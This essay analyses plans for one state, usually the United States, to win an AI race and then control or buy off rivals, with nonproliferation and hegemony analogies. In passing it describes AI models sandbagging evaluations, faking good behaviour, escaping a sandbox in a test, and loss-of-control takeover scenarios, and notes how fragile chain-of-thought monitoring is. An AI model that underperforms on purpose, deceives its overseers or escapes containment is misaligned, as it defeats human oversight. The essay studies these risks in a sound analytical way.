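# Single-State Theories of Victory for Advanced AI

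## What a single-state plan is and what it would have to achieve

A single-state theory of victory is a plan for one government to bring the world safely through the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. That government, in most versions the American one, builds the most advanced systems first. It then uses its lead to keep other countries and groups from building dangerous ones, either by stopping them outright or by offering them enough of the benefits that they agree not to try.

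Alternatives to a single-state plan include relying on a treaty that halts the most dangerous work, on regulated companies, or on defensive technology that stays ahead of attack. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues count nine strategic visions, which differ in how much governments do, how centralised development becomes and how the great powers deal with each other. The choice among them already affects policy. Delaney and colleagues point out, for example, that a longer American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

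### The technology and its dangers

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in much the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such systems might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Expected arrival dates have quickly moved closer. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

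The term "super intelligence" has recently become ambiguous in American official usage. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that agencies must now say "super intelligence" instead, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean an ordinary chatbot. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with companies and the public. It has no budget or statutory authority, and it is not a project to build superintelligence.

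Being first seems so valuable because there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and the improved systems then do better research, so that AI ability rises rapidly. Rendall and colleagues extend this loop to hardware, since AI could also improve chips and the factories that make them, and they see early signs of the loop in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. They also report the main doubt, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

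Four dangers recur in this literature. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, writing for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, list them as follows:

- Loss of control: AI systems pursue goals of their own and disempower humanity, probably causing its extinction.
- Misuse: people use AI to cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, for instance with biological weapons.
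- War: great powers fight over AI.
- Lock-in: some values or rulers become nearly impossible to replace, as under a stable global dictatorship.

A single-state plan addresses these risks very unevenly. Keeping dangerous AI under one state's control is among the most direct answers to misuse that anyone has proposed, but it seems more likely to cause lock-in than to prevent it. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the plan, rate only its misuse risk as low. Rendall and colleagues describe the change as a move from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. They add that if people lose control of superintelligence, the AI may end up at the top of that hierarchy instead of the state that built it.

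### What would count as victory

"Theory of victory" is a military term for the conditions that count as winning and a broad account of how to bring them about. The research group Convergence Analysis applies the term to AI. It says a theory of victory consists of an end state and a strategy, each of which must meet its own criteria.

The end state has to be secure, meaning that risk from AI falls to a negligible level and stays there, with an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. This is a strict requirement because small yearly risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe were a steady 1% a year, for example, the chance of getting through a century would be about 37% (0.99^100). An expected time to failure of a thousand years needs a yearly risk of about 0.1%. The end state must also leave later choices open. A secure dictatorship would fail this test, and so would a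 merely mediocre order that nobody could revise.

The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do, which rules out merely hoping that AI progress hits a wall. The whole theory should also be robust, meaning that it works in any future that could reasonably happen, whether AI progress is fast or slow and whether AI is easy or hard to keep under control. A robust theory may be a set of conditional plans, one for each kind of future.

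One end state that Convergence Analysis considers is the "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Several powers could set one up by agreement, or the first to build the technology could impose it. In the single-state plan, a government controls the Leviathan and, at least at the start, imposes it on others. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) describes a "Strategic Advantage" strategy in which one nation or a small coalition races to build powerful AI. This strategy combines the Leviathan with the requirements that the AI share human values and that its overseers be accountable.

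This strategy looks weakest on robustness. Martin and colleagues find it most attractive when powerful AI is less than about five years away and controlling it is easy or moderately hard. If control is very hard, they argue, it no longer matters who builds it first. If the technology is decades away, an early race brings the danger forward without any benefit. They also think the strategy is unusually difficult to abandon, because arms races are hard to wind down. A government that chose it after misjudging the timeline or the difficulty of control might not be able to correct the mistake.

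### First, dominant, safe

Arguments about AI races often run together three achievements: building the technology first, dominating other states with it, and ending the danger.

The standard term for dominance is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry, adds that this level depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also explains that a state able to destroy its rivals does not dominate them if they can destroy it in return, so dominance may require safety from existing and future attacks.

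*AGI and World Government* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, describes what such an advantage might allow. The first project to reach superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. Its likelihood would depend on how fast the intelligence explosion runs, how long it lasts and how little the leading project needs from outsiders.

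*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect the first builder to prevail think it would become dominant. They expect AI to take over most AI research. The pace of progress would then depend on whose AI is best, so a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would use its AI to develop weapons and industry, become able to neutralise its rivals' defences with little loss to itself, and stop their AI programmes. People who expect AI to replace much human labour without overturning military power reject the claim that it would produce weapons that beat everyone. Those who expect AI to cause human extinction accept nearly all of this reasoning but deny that the leader would control what it builds.

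A state can also lose its lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough its owner can defend, and that there may not be one. The United States had the atomic bomb first, in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* goes further and denies that AI has a finish line. That seems too strong as an objection to this plan, since an intelligence explosion might create something close to one. But it does mean that passing some test of general intelligence before China would not by itself decide the competition.

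Dominance does not end the danger either. A dominant state could lose control of its own AI, or fall to a faction that uses the AI against its citizens. It might hold back from using its power for fear of abuse, or find that its voters will not accept the surveillance needed to stop every hidden AI project. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how a victorious project would reach a world with no significant yearly risk of extinction. "Exit" is a useful word for the point after which the risk of an AI catastrophe stays low without further emergency measures. Reaching it might not require superintelligence. Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming at one specific strategic capability could be safer than building superintelligence and working out afterwards what to do with it.

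### Five conditions

Barnett and Scher name five conditions for an American national project, an effort that the government owns, directs or tightly controls. The examples of failure come mostly from their longer list of ways the project could go wrong.

1. The United States keeps a substantial lead in AI. It must also know that it has one, which is hard to establish when developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately underperform on tests.
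2. Rivals neither sabotage the project nor escalate. Russia might threaten nuclear war over an attempted intelligence explosion, for instance.
3. Dangerous capabilities do not spread. Anyone who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, has the system.
4. The project keeps control of the intelligence explosion. Haste could ruin this even if making AI share its builders' goals turns out to be fairly easy.
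5. Technological superiority becomes stable international control. Superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence, or the measures needed might be politically impossible.

All five conditions have to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 70% each, it is about 17%. For even odds overall, each condition would need a chance of about 87%. There may also be more than five conditions. The longer list of failures has seven entries, and one of them, that AI progress stalls because computing power runs short or automated research pays off too little, has no counterpart among the five.

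The calculation shows how a plan can look reasonable at every step and still probably fail. It is a poor estimate of the real odds, because the conditions are not independent. If five conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the conditions always failed together, and zero if no two ever did, because the five 20% chances of failure would then add up to 100%.

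Some links between the conditions raise the chance of meeting them all. For example, good security protects both the project's lead and its model weights. Suppose a project is equally likely to have good or poor security, and its chance of meeting each of these two conditions is 90% with good security and 50% with poor security. Each condition then has a 70% chance overall. Multiplying the two gives a 49% chance of meeting both, but the actual chance is 53% if the conditions are otherwise independent.

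Haste has the opposite effect. Suppose a fast project has a 90% chance of keeping its lead but only a 50% chance of keeping control of its AI, while a slow project has the reverse. If the government is equally likely to run either one, each condition again has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that both hold is only 45% whichever project it runs.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that harmful links between the plan's conditions follow from its own premises. Racing makes sense if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first. But rivals who believe the same things have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and the pressure to move quickly makes losing control more likely. Supporters can reply that success late in the process makes the remaining conditions easier to meet, since a government with a superintelligence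 that reliably did what it wanted would have far better tools for preventing proliferation and enforcing a settlement than any government has now. Both points can be true, because the links do the most harm before superintelligence is built and become most helpful once a controlled one exists. Supporters therefore cannot count the late advantages without first explaining how the project would survive until then.

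A low figure doesn't settle the choice of plan either, since a treaty or a moratorium has its own chain of conditions. Amadori argues in *The Three Filters* that every survival plan has to block all the main routes to disaster, and that solving alignment alone would not be enough. The failures also differ in kind, because losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody to bargain with, while losing the lead might leave several AI powers and time to bargain.

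### Force, consent and custody

Single-state plans differ in what the winner does with its position. In the bluntest version, rule by force, the leading state stops every other advanced AI programme by threat or attack, and keeps doing so for as long as others could restart. This approach needs nobody's agreement, but it gives rivals the strongest motive to strike early, and whatever order follows depends on the winner's restraint.

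Leadership by consent relies on a bargain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed one in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept nonproliferation rules to keep dangerous AI from spreading. This blurs the line between consent and force, because the offer is meant to come when refusing is hopeless. A country that accepts on those terms may comply for years and still resent the arrangement, or it may doubt that the promises will outlast the American government that made them.

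Under temporary custody, the winner holds its power only while people work out what should replace it. Forethought proposes a binding agreement to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, like the one the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat made. Forethought argues that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government for an age of superintelligence, and that people would do it better later, with the help of advanced AI. It wants a coalition of democracies to hold the power in the meantime, so that if one member turned authoritarian the others could resist. A single state acting as custodian would have no such partners, and by the deadline it might be strong enough to ignore it.

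## The case for an American project that wins and then forbids rivals

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had been on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he had a financial stake in the technology he was warning about. He presents the government project mainly as a prediction. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects one by 2027 or 2028 whether anyone likes it or not, and argues that starting early would be much less chaotic than starting late.

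Five months later, the idea reached Congress as the first of ten key recommendations from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the project national priority for supplies. The USCC's definition of AGI includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

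Two longer proposals followed in 2025. In January, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, urged him to fund several "moonshot" programmes at once. The most detailed study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), came out in April. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, based it on a year's work and more than 100 interviews, many with intelligence officers, special forces operators and researchers at AI companies. They cite both Aschenbrenner and the Commission, but focus more on how a project could succeed than on whether to have one.

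### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence is near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a notice for a talk Aschenbrenner gave there, summarises his calculation. The computing power used in training grows about 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms contribute as much again. Together they multiply effective computing power by ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. Turning chatbots into agents that work on their own adds to this. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, AI went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a bright secondary-school pupil, so he thought another jump of that size, to AGI, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. AGI would then automate AI research. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The most debatable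 is probably the conversion of computing power into school years, since it is a matter of judgement, while researchers can measure the trends in computing.

Aschenbrenner next claims that superintelligence would decide military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the essays, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of technology. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, each year of lead would be worth about ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

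Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. These are conjectures about what a billion superintelligent researchers might invent.

Advocates also assume that China would go ahead if the United States held back. Aschenbrenner thought China could make adequate AI chips at two to three times the cost for the same performance. He thought it could also build more generating capacity than the United States, since it had added about as much in ten years as the United States has in total, and that it could steal any algorithms it lacked. He calls a safety treaty fanciful, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a secret crash programme becomes too tempting. Harris and Harris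 report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Many of these people have spent their careers working against those two states, which makes their view weaker evidence.

The preference for an American winner rests on a comparison between democracy and dictatorship. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could police the population with perfectly obedient robots and detect disloyalty almost without error, so no coup or revolt would ever threaten him. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, made a similar comparison in an interview with Axios (2025). Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would take American democracy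 over the Chinese government any day. This doesn't really answer the question, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would obey neither government. The comparison also doesn't show that an American winner would be safe. Harris and Harris concede that an American political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history.

Aschenbrenner argues that a government must run the project, mainly for security. Keeping China's intelligence services out would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physically guarded data centres, which he thinks no start-up can provide. He adds that a government could make competing companies slow down together. He also argues that courts, legislatures and a military chain of command already restrain a government, whereas a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the state. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's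 Receipts*, calls the plan the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history and contrasts it with Aschenbrenner's declared faith in private enterprise. That probably overstates the plan, because Aschenbrenner expects something looser than outright state ownership, such as a joint venture or the kind of contracts the Pentagon has with Boeing.

The argument relies heavily on the remaining premise, that a clear lead would give the project time to work on safety. That depends on what the project would do with its lead.

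### From secure labs to a settlement

The plan begins with security because rivals can copy the work of insecure labs. Until the labs are secure, Harris and Harris write, "there is no lead for us to lose." Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies do not, so a breakthrough at a private American lab may strengthen China's military before it strengthens America's. Harris and Harris propose delaying China's progress and securing American research, and only then advancing towards a superintelligence that people can control. The effort to delay China would include offensive operations against Chinese AI projects from the first day.

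In Aschenbrenner's account, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. Allies join through something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research. The project then runs perhaps a hundred million copies of an AGI as automated researchers, which make a decade's progress in a year and soon produce superintelligence. The project first uses superintelligence for defense, to protect infrastructure from hacking, prepare for new biological weapons and shut down runaway AI from less careful projects.

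The Special Competitive Studies Project instead recommends several parallel programmes, arguing that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did. One would be at a military base in the Washington area, led by a general. Running several programmes would improve the odds that at least one succeeds, but it would also make a pause harder to arrange, because several teams would have to stop at once.

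In Aschenbrenner's plan, once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers to share the benefits with its adversaries if they agree to nonproliferation. He compares this arrangement to nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power ultimately backed the rules. The United States would enforce the AI rules too, if necessary.

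He says much less about how this would work. China would need convincing evidence that it had lost, but that evidence would be inside one of the most secret projects in the world. He does not say who would inspect Chinese data centres, or what would happen to a country that refused the offer or cheated. It is also hard to see how the United States could promise not to interfere in China's affairs while policing its most important technology.

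The other proposals are vaguer still about this last step. Harris and Harris say that a key objective is "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the world, but the details are blacked out in the published text. These capabilities would presumably disable rival AI programmes, but a reader cannot tell whether the United States would use them once, repeatedly or only as a threat. Harris and Harris also hope for tamper-proof chips that could verify an agreement without the parties having to trust each other, though they think these are years away.

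The Special Competitive Studies Project asks for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others have weaponised against the United States, which is narrower than forbidding rivals to build AGI. Yet it ends its memo by promising American dominance for the next century, without explaining how those options would lead to that dominance. The USCC's recommendation goes no further than acquiring AGI, and Kuiken told Axios that the Commission had largely left even the method of building it to the executive branch.

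### A narrower target

Barnett and Scher oppose the race, but they ask whether a government that insisted on racing could choose a specific strategic capability and build AI only as intelligent as that capability required. A weaker AI would be less likely to escape control, and the project might never need an intelligence explosion. One candidate is AI that can replace human workers but is no more capable than they are, which might give its owner a large economic lead and eventually stable control. Others include cyberattack, very strong defensive technology and persuasion. For each one, the government would have to know how intelligent the AI must be, how quickly the project could build it and whether other countries could retaliate.

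Harris and Harris similarly recommend that the project prioritize the narrowest tools that would secure a lasting advantage over China, unless the project becomes confident that it can control a broad superintelligence.

Keeping the advantage would be difficult because everyone else would keep working. An economic lead might take years to turn into control, and China could spend those years building superintelligence itself. The chosen capability would therefore have to stop rival programmes everywhere and keep them stopped. An AI able to do that might be nearly as dangerous as the one the project was trying to avoid. Barnett and Scher present the narrower target as a research question and do not identify a capability that would be both sufficient and safe.

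### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner argues that the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether superintelligence goes well. A project with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A project with a two-month lead would fall four months behind if it delayed that long.

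But the United States also needs its lead to impose terms on others, and any months it uses for safety shrink that lead. Suppose it is 24 months ahead and needs to stay 12 months ahead to dominate, which leaves 12 months for safety. If dominance takes an 18-month lead, only six are left, and if the United States started just ten months ahead, it would have none in either case. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of only months could be decisive. That would leave more time for safety, but it would make misjudging the lead far more dangerous, because a rival thought to be a year behind might be about to win.

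The project could use the time to pursue the best-developed plans at the leading labs, which Harris and Harris describe. Researchers would first have to become much better at reading an AI's internal workings, to tell when it was deceiving them. Next, they would need a way to remove dangerous tendencies rather than merely hide them. They would then have to hope their methods still worked on the next, more capable generation. The first two steps need major breakthroughs, which might take three months or thirty years. Based on conversations with 12 current and former lab researchers, the Harrises report typical estimates of a 10% to 80% chance of losing control of superintelligence.

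Automated researchers could do some of this work, and Barnett and Scher suggest preparing detailed research projects for them in advance, since human experts will have little time to do so during an intelligence explosion. They also want a plan under which the project either builds AI with the right goals or safely discovers that its approach is too dangerous. Under one possible plan, the project would first show that the AI is too weak to cause a disaster, then that safeguards would contain it even if it tried, and then that its goals are sound. People would defer to its judgement only after that. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone yet understands AI well enough to write a safe enough plan of this kind.

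Even two years may not be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. This would give governments and society time to prepare, as well as allow more time for technical work.

Time helps only if the project is willing to stop. Harris and Harris name three reasons to halt development: a serious security breach, technical evidence that controlling superintelligence would be too difficult, and signs that oversight is about to fail. They want different leaders to sign off on major decisions, and a full-time official for AI control who reports directly to the project's leadership. But they set no threshold for "too difficult", and they expect real warning signs to be ambiguous and easy to dismiss. Many lab insiders told them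 that, under pressure, the leaders of their own labs would not act on signs of deception. Barnett and Scher add that an advanced AI could fake good behaviour convincingly, in which case there might be no warning.

Aschenbrenner imagines a project whose safety measurements are ambiguous. A three-month delay would give more confidence, but there are intelligence reports that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle this well, but thinks start-ups would probably do worse. On his premises, the pressure to continue would be enormous, because losing the race would mean living under an authoritarian superpower. A lead would let the project stop without losing, but whether it did so would still depend on who was in charge and how much evidence they demanded.

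### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. That was already coming true in July 2025, when experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest is for school pupils, but most people with doctorates would struggle with its problems.

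Software engineering is also changing fast. Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to start automating it widely by 2027 or 2028. In early 2025, researchers told Harris and Harris that AI able to do most of it was less than a year away. Some lab insiders told them that AI already wrote up to half of their lab's code, and that they expected it to write three-quarters by the end of 2025. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. But engineers also decide what to build and check that it works, so the share of code AI writes overstates how much of their job it has taken over.

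Aschenbrenner also predicted frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own. Harris and Harris describe an early and much milder sign from an unpublished test, in which a leading lab's model got much further than its researchers expected in trying to break out of a closed software environment.

The Harrises doubted that developers could rely for long on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, a concern that bears directly on when to stop. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, likewise warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that such monitoring is fragile and could stop working as training methods change.

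The political forecasts are harder to score. Aschenbrenner's deadline for a government project has not passed, but the Super Intelligence Force is not such a project. The dates he gave for the intelligence explosion (2028 or 2029) and superintelligence (2030) are also still to come. In June 2024 he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, but outsiders cannot easily check whether he was right, because a successful theft could stay secret for years.

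The size of the American lead is easier to judge, and it matters most for the safety argument. By late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead may be longer. Still, the visible gap is much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. If the gap is close to two months, he would say it leaves no margin for safety.

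## The case for a dominant state that others accept because it shares the benefits

A dominant state would need much less enforcement if most countries preferred its leadership to the alternatives. Aschenbrenner's offer to share benefits could help win this support, but in his plan the offer comes last, once refusing is hopeless. Other writers would make the offer much earlier, hoping to persuade most of the world before anyone has won the race.

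Scholars of the world economy have long debated whether countries will follow a leader because of what it provides. According to hegemonic stability theory, order among states is most stable when one dominant state, the hegemon, supplies and enforces it.

### The theory and its two versions

Charles Kindleberger, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea to explain the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country was steadying the world economy. Britain was willing to do so but no longer had the means, and the United States, which did, was unwilling. Such a leader would keep its market open to foreign goods, lend abroad during downturns, and provide emergency finance in a crisis. It should expect to pay more than its share. Cohen (2008) points out in *A Really Big Question* that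 Kindleberger had helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, and describes the theory as that plan "writ large".

Political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner also gave a dominant state the central role, but they saw it as self-interested rather than generous. In Gilpin's account, powerful states build an order to serve themselves, and it lasts until rising powers expect to gain more than they lose by changing it. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that free trade depends on a leading power that finds openness useful for its own goals. It might force markets open, or threaten to cut off trade and investment unless others share its costs. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, calls the generous version "benevolent" and the self-interested version "coercive".

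The historical evidence is mixed. The theory roughly fits the late nineteenth century, when Britain led, and the decades after 1945, when the United States did, but two hegemons are a small sample. Krasner's own argument explained only three of the six periods he examined. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared the classical gold standard, the interwar years and the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, and found evidence both for and against the theory. A better test seemed to be coming in the 1970s, when most scholars thought American dominance was ending. The American share of world output had fallen from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter. But Cohen recounts that the decline later levelled off, so nobody saw how the order would fare without its hegemon.

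### Who pays for a public good

Kindleberger treats stability as a public good. Countries benefit from it whether or not they help provide it, and one country's use doesn't leave less for others. Because everyone would rather let someone else provide such goods, they often go unsupplied even when they are worth far more than they cost.

Suppose a public good costs 100 and brings total benefits of 300. A state that receives 40% of the benefits gains 120, so it will pay the whole cost itself, and everyone else gets 180 without paying. A state that receives 25% gains only 75, so it won't pay alone, and the good isn't provided even though it is worth three times its cost. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) makes the general point that relatively large actors have more reason than small ones to provide such goods and to organise others to help.

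A coercive hegemon with a 40% share would make the others help pay for the good. If they had to contribute 60, its net gain would rise from 20 to 80, and they would still be 120 better off than without the good. It could demand almost 180, far more than the good costs, before they would prefer to go without, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair.

If there is no hegemon but two states receive 25% each, they gain 150 together. They can each pay 50 towards the cost and finish 25 ahead. Each has a reason to pay as long as the other does, because the good disappears if either drops out. Snidal's main objection is that a small group can replace a hegemon. The theory holds only if the issue at stake is a public good and states cannot act collectively, and he thinks the second assumption will probably fail. He also uses simple models to show that a hegemon's decline can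 leave states better off overall, with the gains divided more fairly. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline, but they thought Snidal had defended the point badly, so they built a different model for it.

Small groups can also have difficulty supplying the good. If four states have 25% each, any two could supply it, but each would rather leave the job to the others.

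Robert Keohane, who named the theory but did not accept it, argues in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international rules and institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so an order that a hegemon founded can outlast the hegemon's dominance. For AI, this favours temporary custody over permanent rule. A dominant state might be useful for setting up inspections and a system of shared benefits, but much less necessary ten years later.

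### How much of this carries over to AI

Preventing dangerous AI is partly a public good. If nobody builds a system that escapes control or helps terrorists make a plague, countries that did nothing to prevent it are as safe as those that contributed. But an American monopoly on superintelligence is valuable to the United States only while others lack the technology. The same policy would protect China from runaway AI and expose it to American power. If China valued the protection at 75 and the exposure at minus 90, it would want the policy to fail even if it fully agreed about the danger. Keohane warns that international arrangements such as alliances and cartels can benefit their members while harming everyone else.

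Protection from dangerous AI is also hard for one state to supply. Kindleberger's leader could make emergency loans with its own money, but American spending at home cannot stop another country from building dangerous AI. Economists call this kind of public good a weakest-link good, because the least careful participant determines how much protection everyone gets. Smallpox eradication was similar, since one country with an uncontrolled outbreak could have reinfected the others. A leader can supply such a good only by getting others to act or, in the case of AI, to refrain from acting. In benefit-sharing plans the leader therefore pays the followers, whereas in the coercive version of the theory the followers pay.

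Paying countries not to build dangerous AI can be expensive. Suppose ten countries could build it, and stopping all of them is worth 120 to the leader. The deal is worth making if each country accepts 10, for a total of 100, but not if each wants 13, for a total of 130. The last country to sign has the most bargaining power, because once the leader has paid the other nine, a refusal would make those payments worthless. That country can therefore ask for nearly 120. The leader could avoid this by paying nobody until everyone has signed, but then one government could block the deal. The leader could also threaten the holdout, but it would then be relying on the force that benefit-sharing was supposed to replace.

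Snidal's small group looks promising for AI, since few countries can build the most advanced systems and few make the equipment behind advanced chips. But members need to notice when one of them stops cooperating, and a secret AI project could be hard to detect. Barnett and Scher suggest that a hidden data centre would be much less likely if the major powers began tracking every AI chip now. A hegemon would need the same information, so the risk of secret projects isn't really a reason to prefer one to a small group.

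The stakes of being cheated matter more. Keohane describes two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent. If they belong to the same mafia, they stay silent, because anyone who confesses can expect to be murdered. Trade disputes resemble the mafia case, since governments meet again and can punish each other. A country that lost a race to superintelligence might have no later chance to punish anyone. How well cooperation among equals would work for AI therefore depends heavily on whether a secret lead could be decisive.

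### Access in exchange for restraint

The usual model for an AI bargain comes from nuclear policy. The United States first tried to keep its atomic knowledge secret, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb anyway. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the United Nations. The nuclear powers would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Congress loosened the secrecy law the next year, and the United States began helping other countries build research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957.

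The Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the idea into a formal exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. In Article VI, members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of the countries without weapons think the nuclear powers have not honoured that promise.

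Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. It is hard to know how much shared technology contributed to this, because American military protection and the threat of sanctions also discouraged many countries from building a bomb. Sharing sometimes backfired. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, using heavy water from the United States. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes.

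This danger could be worse with AI. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a general-purpose model that helps design medicines may also help design pathogens. Still, the basic exchange is common. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that the past security agreements it examines use benefit-sharing to attract members, but that many of the bodies running them lack enforcement powers of their own.

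Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition version, which he calls an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure its chip supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in return for supporting its effort to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off taking the deal than competing.

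In Amodei's version, the last holdout has the weakest bargaining position. It faces a stronger alliance and misses out on benefits that the coalition can withhold, though the coalition cannot withhold the safety that comes from preventing dangerous AI. But if the holdout can build something very dangerous by itself, it has the bargaining power of the tenth country in the earlier example. Some governments may also reject Amodei's terms, because an autocracy could agree not to build dangerous AI much more easily than it could agree to promote democracy.

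The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, also from 2024, proposes a less demanding plan. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and stop non-members from undermining those commitments. Their control of the chip supply chain would let them offer or withhold access to chips. The plan is easier to accept than Aschenbrenner's because the leaders would regulate themselves as well as everyone else.

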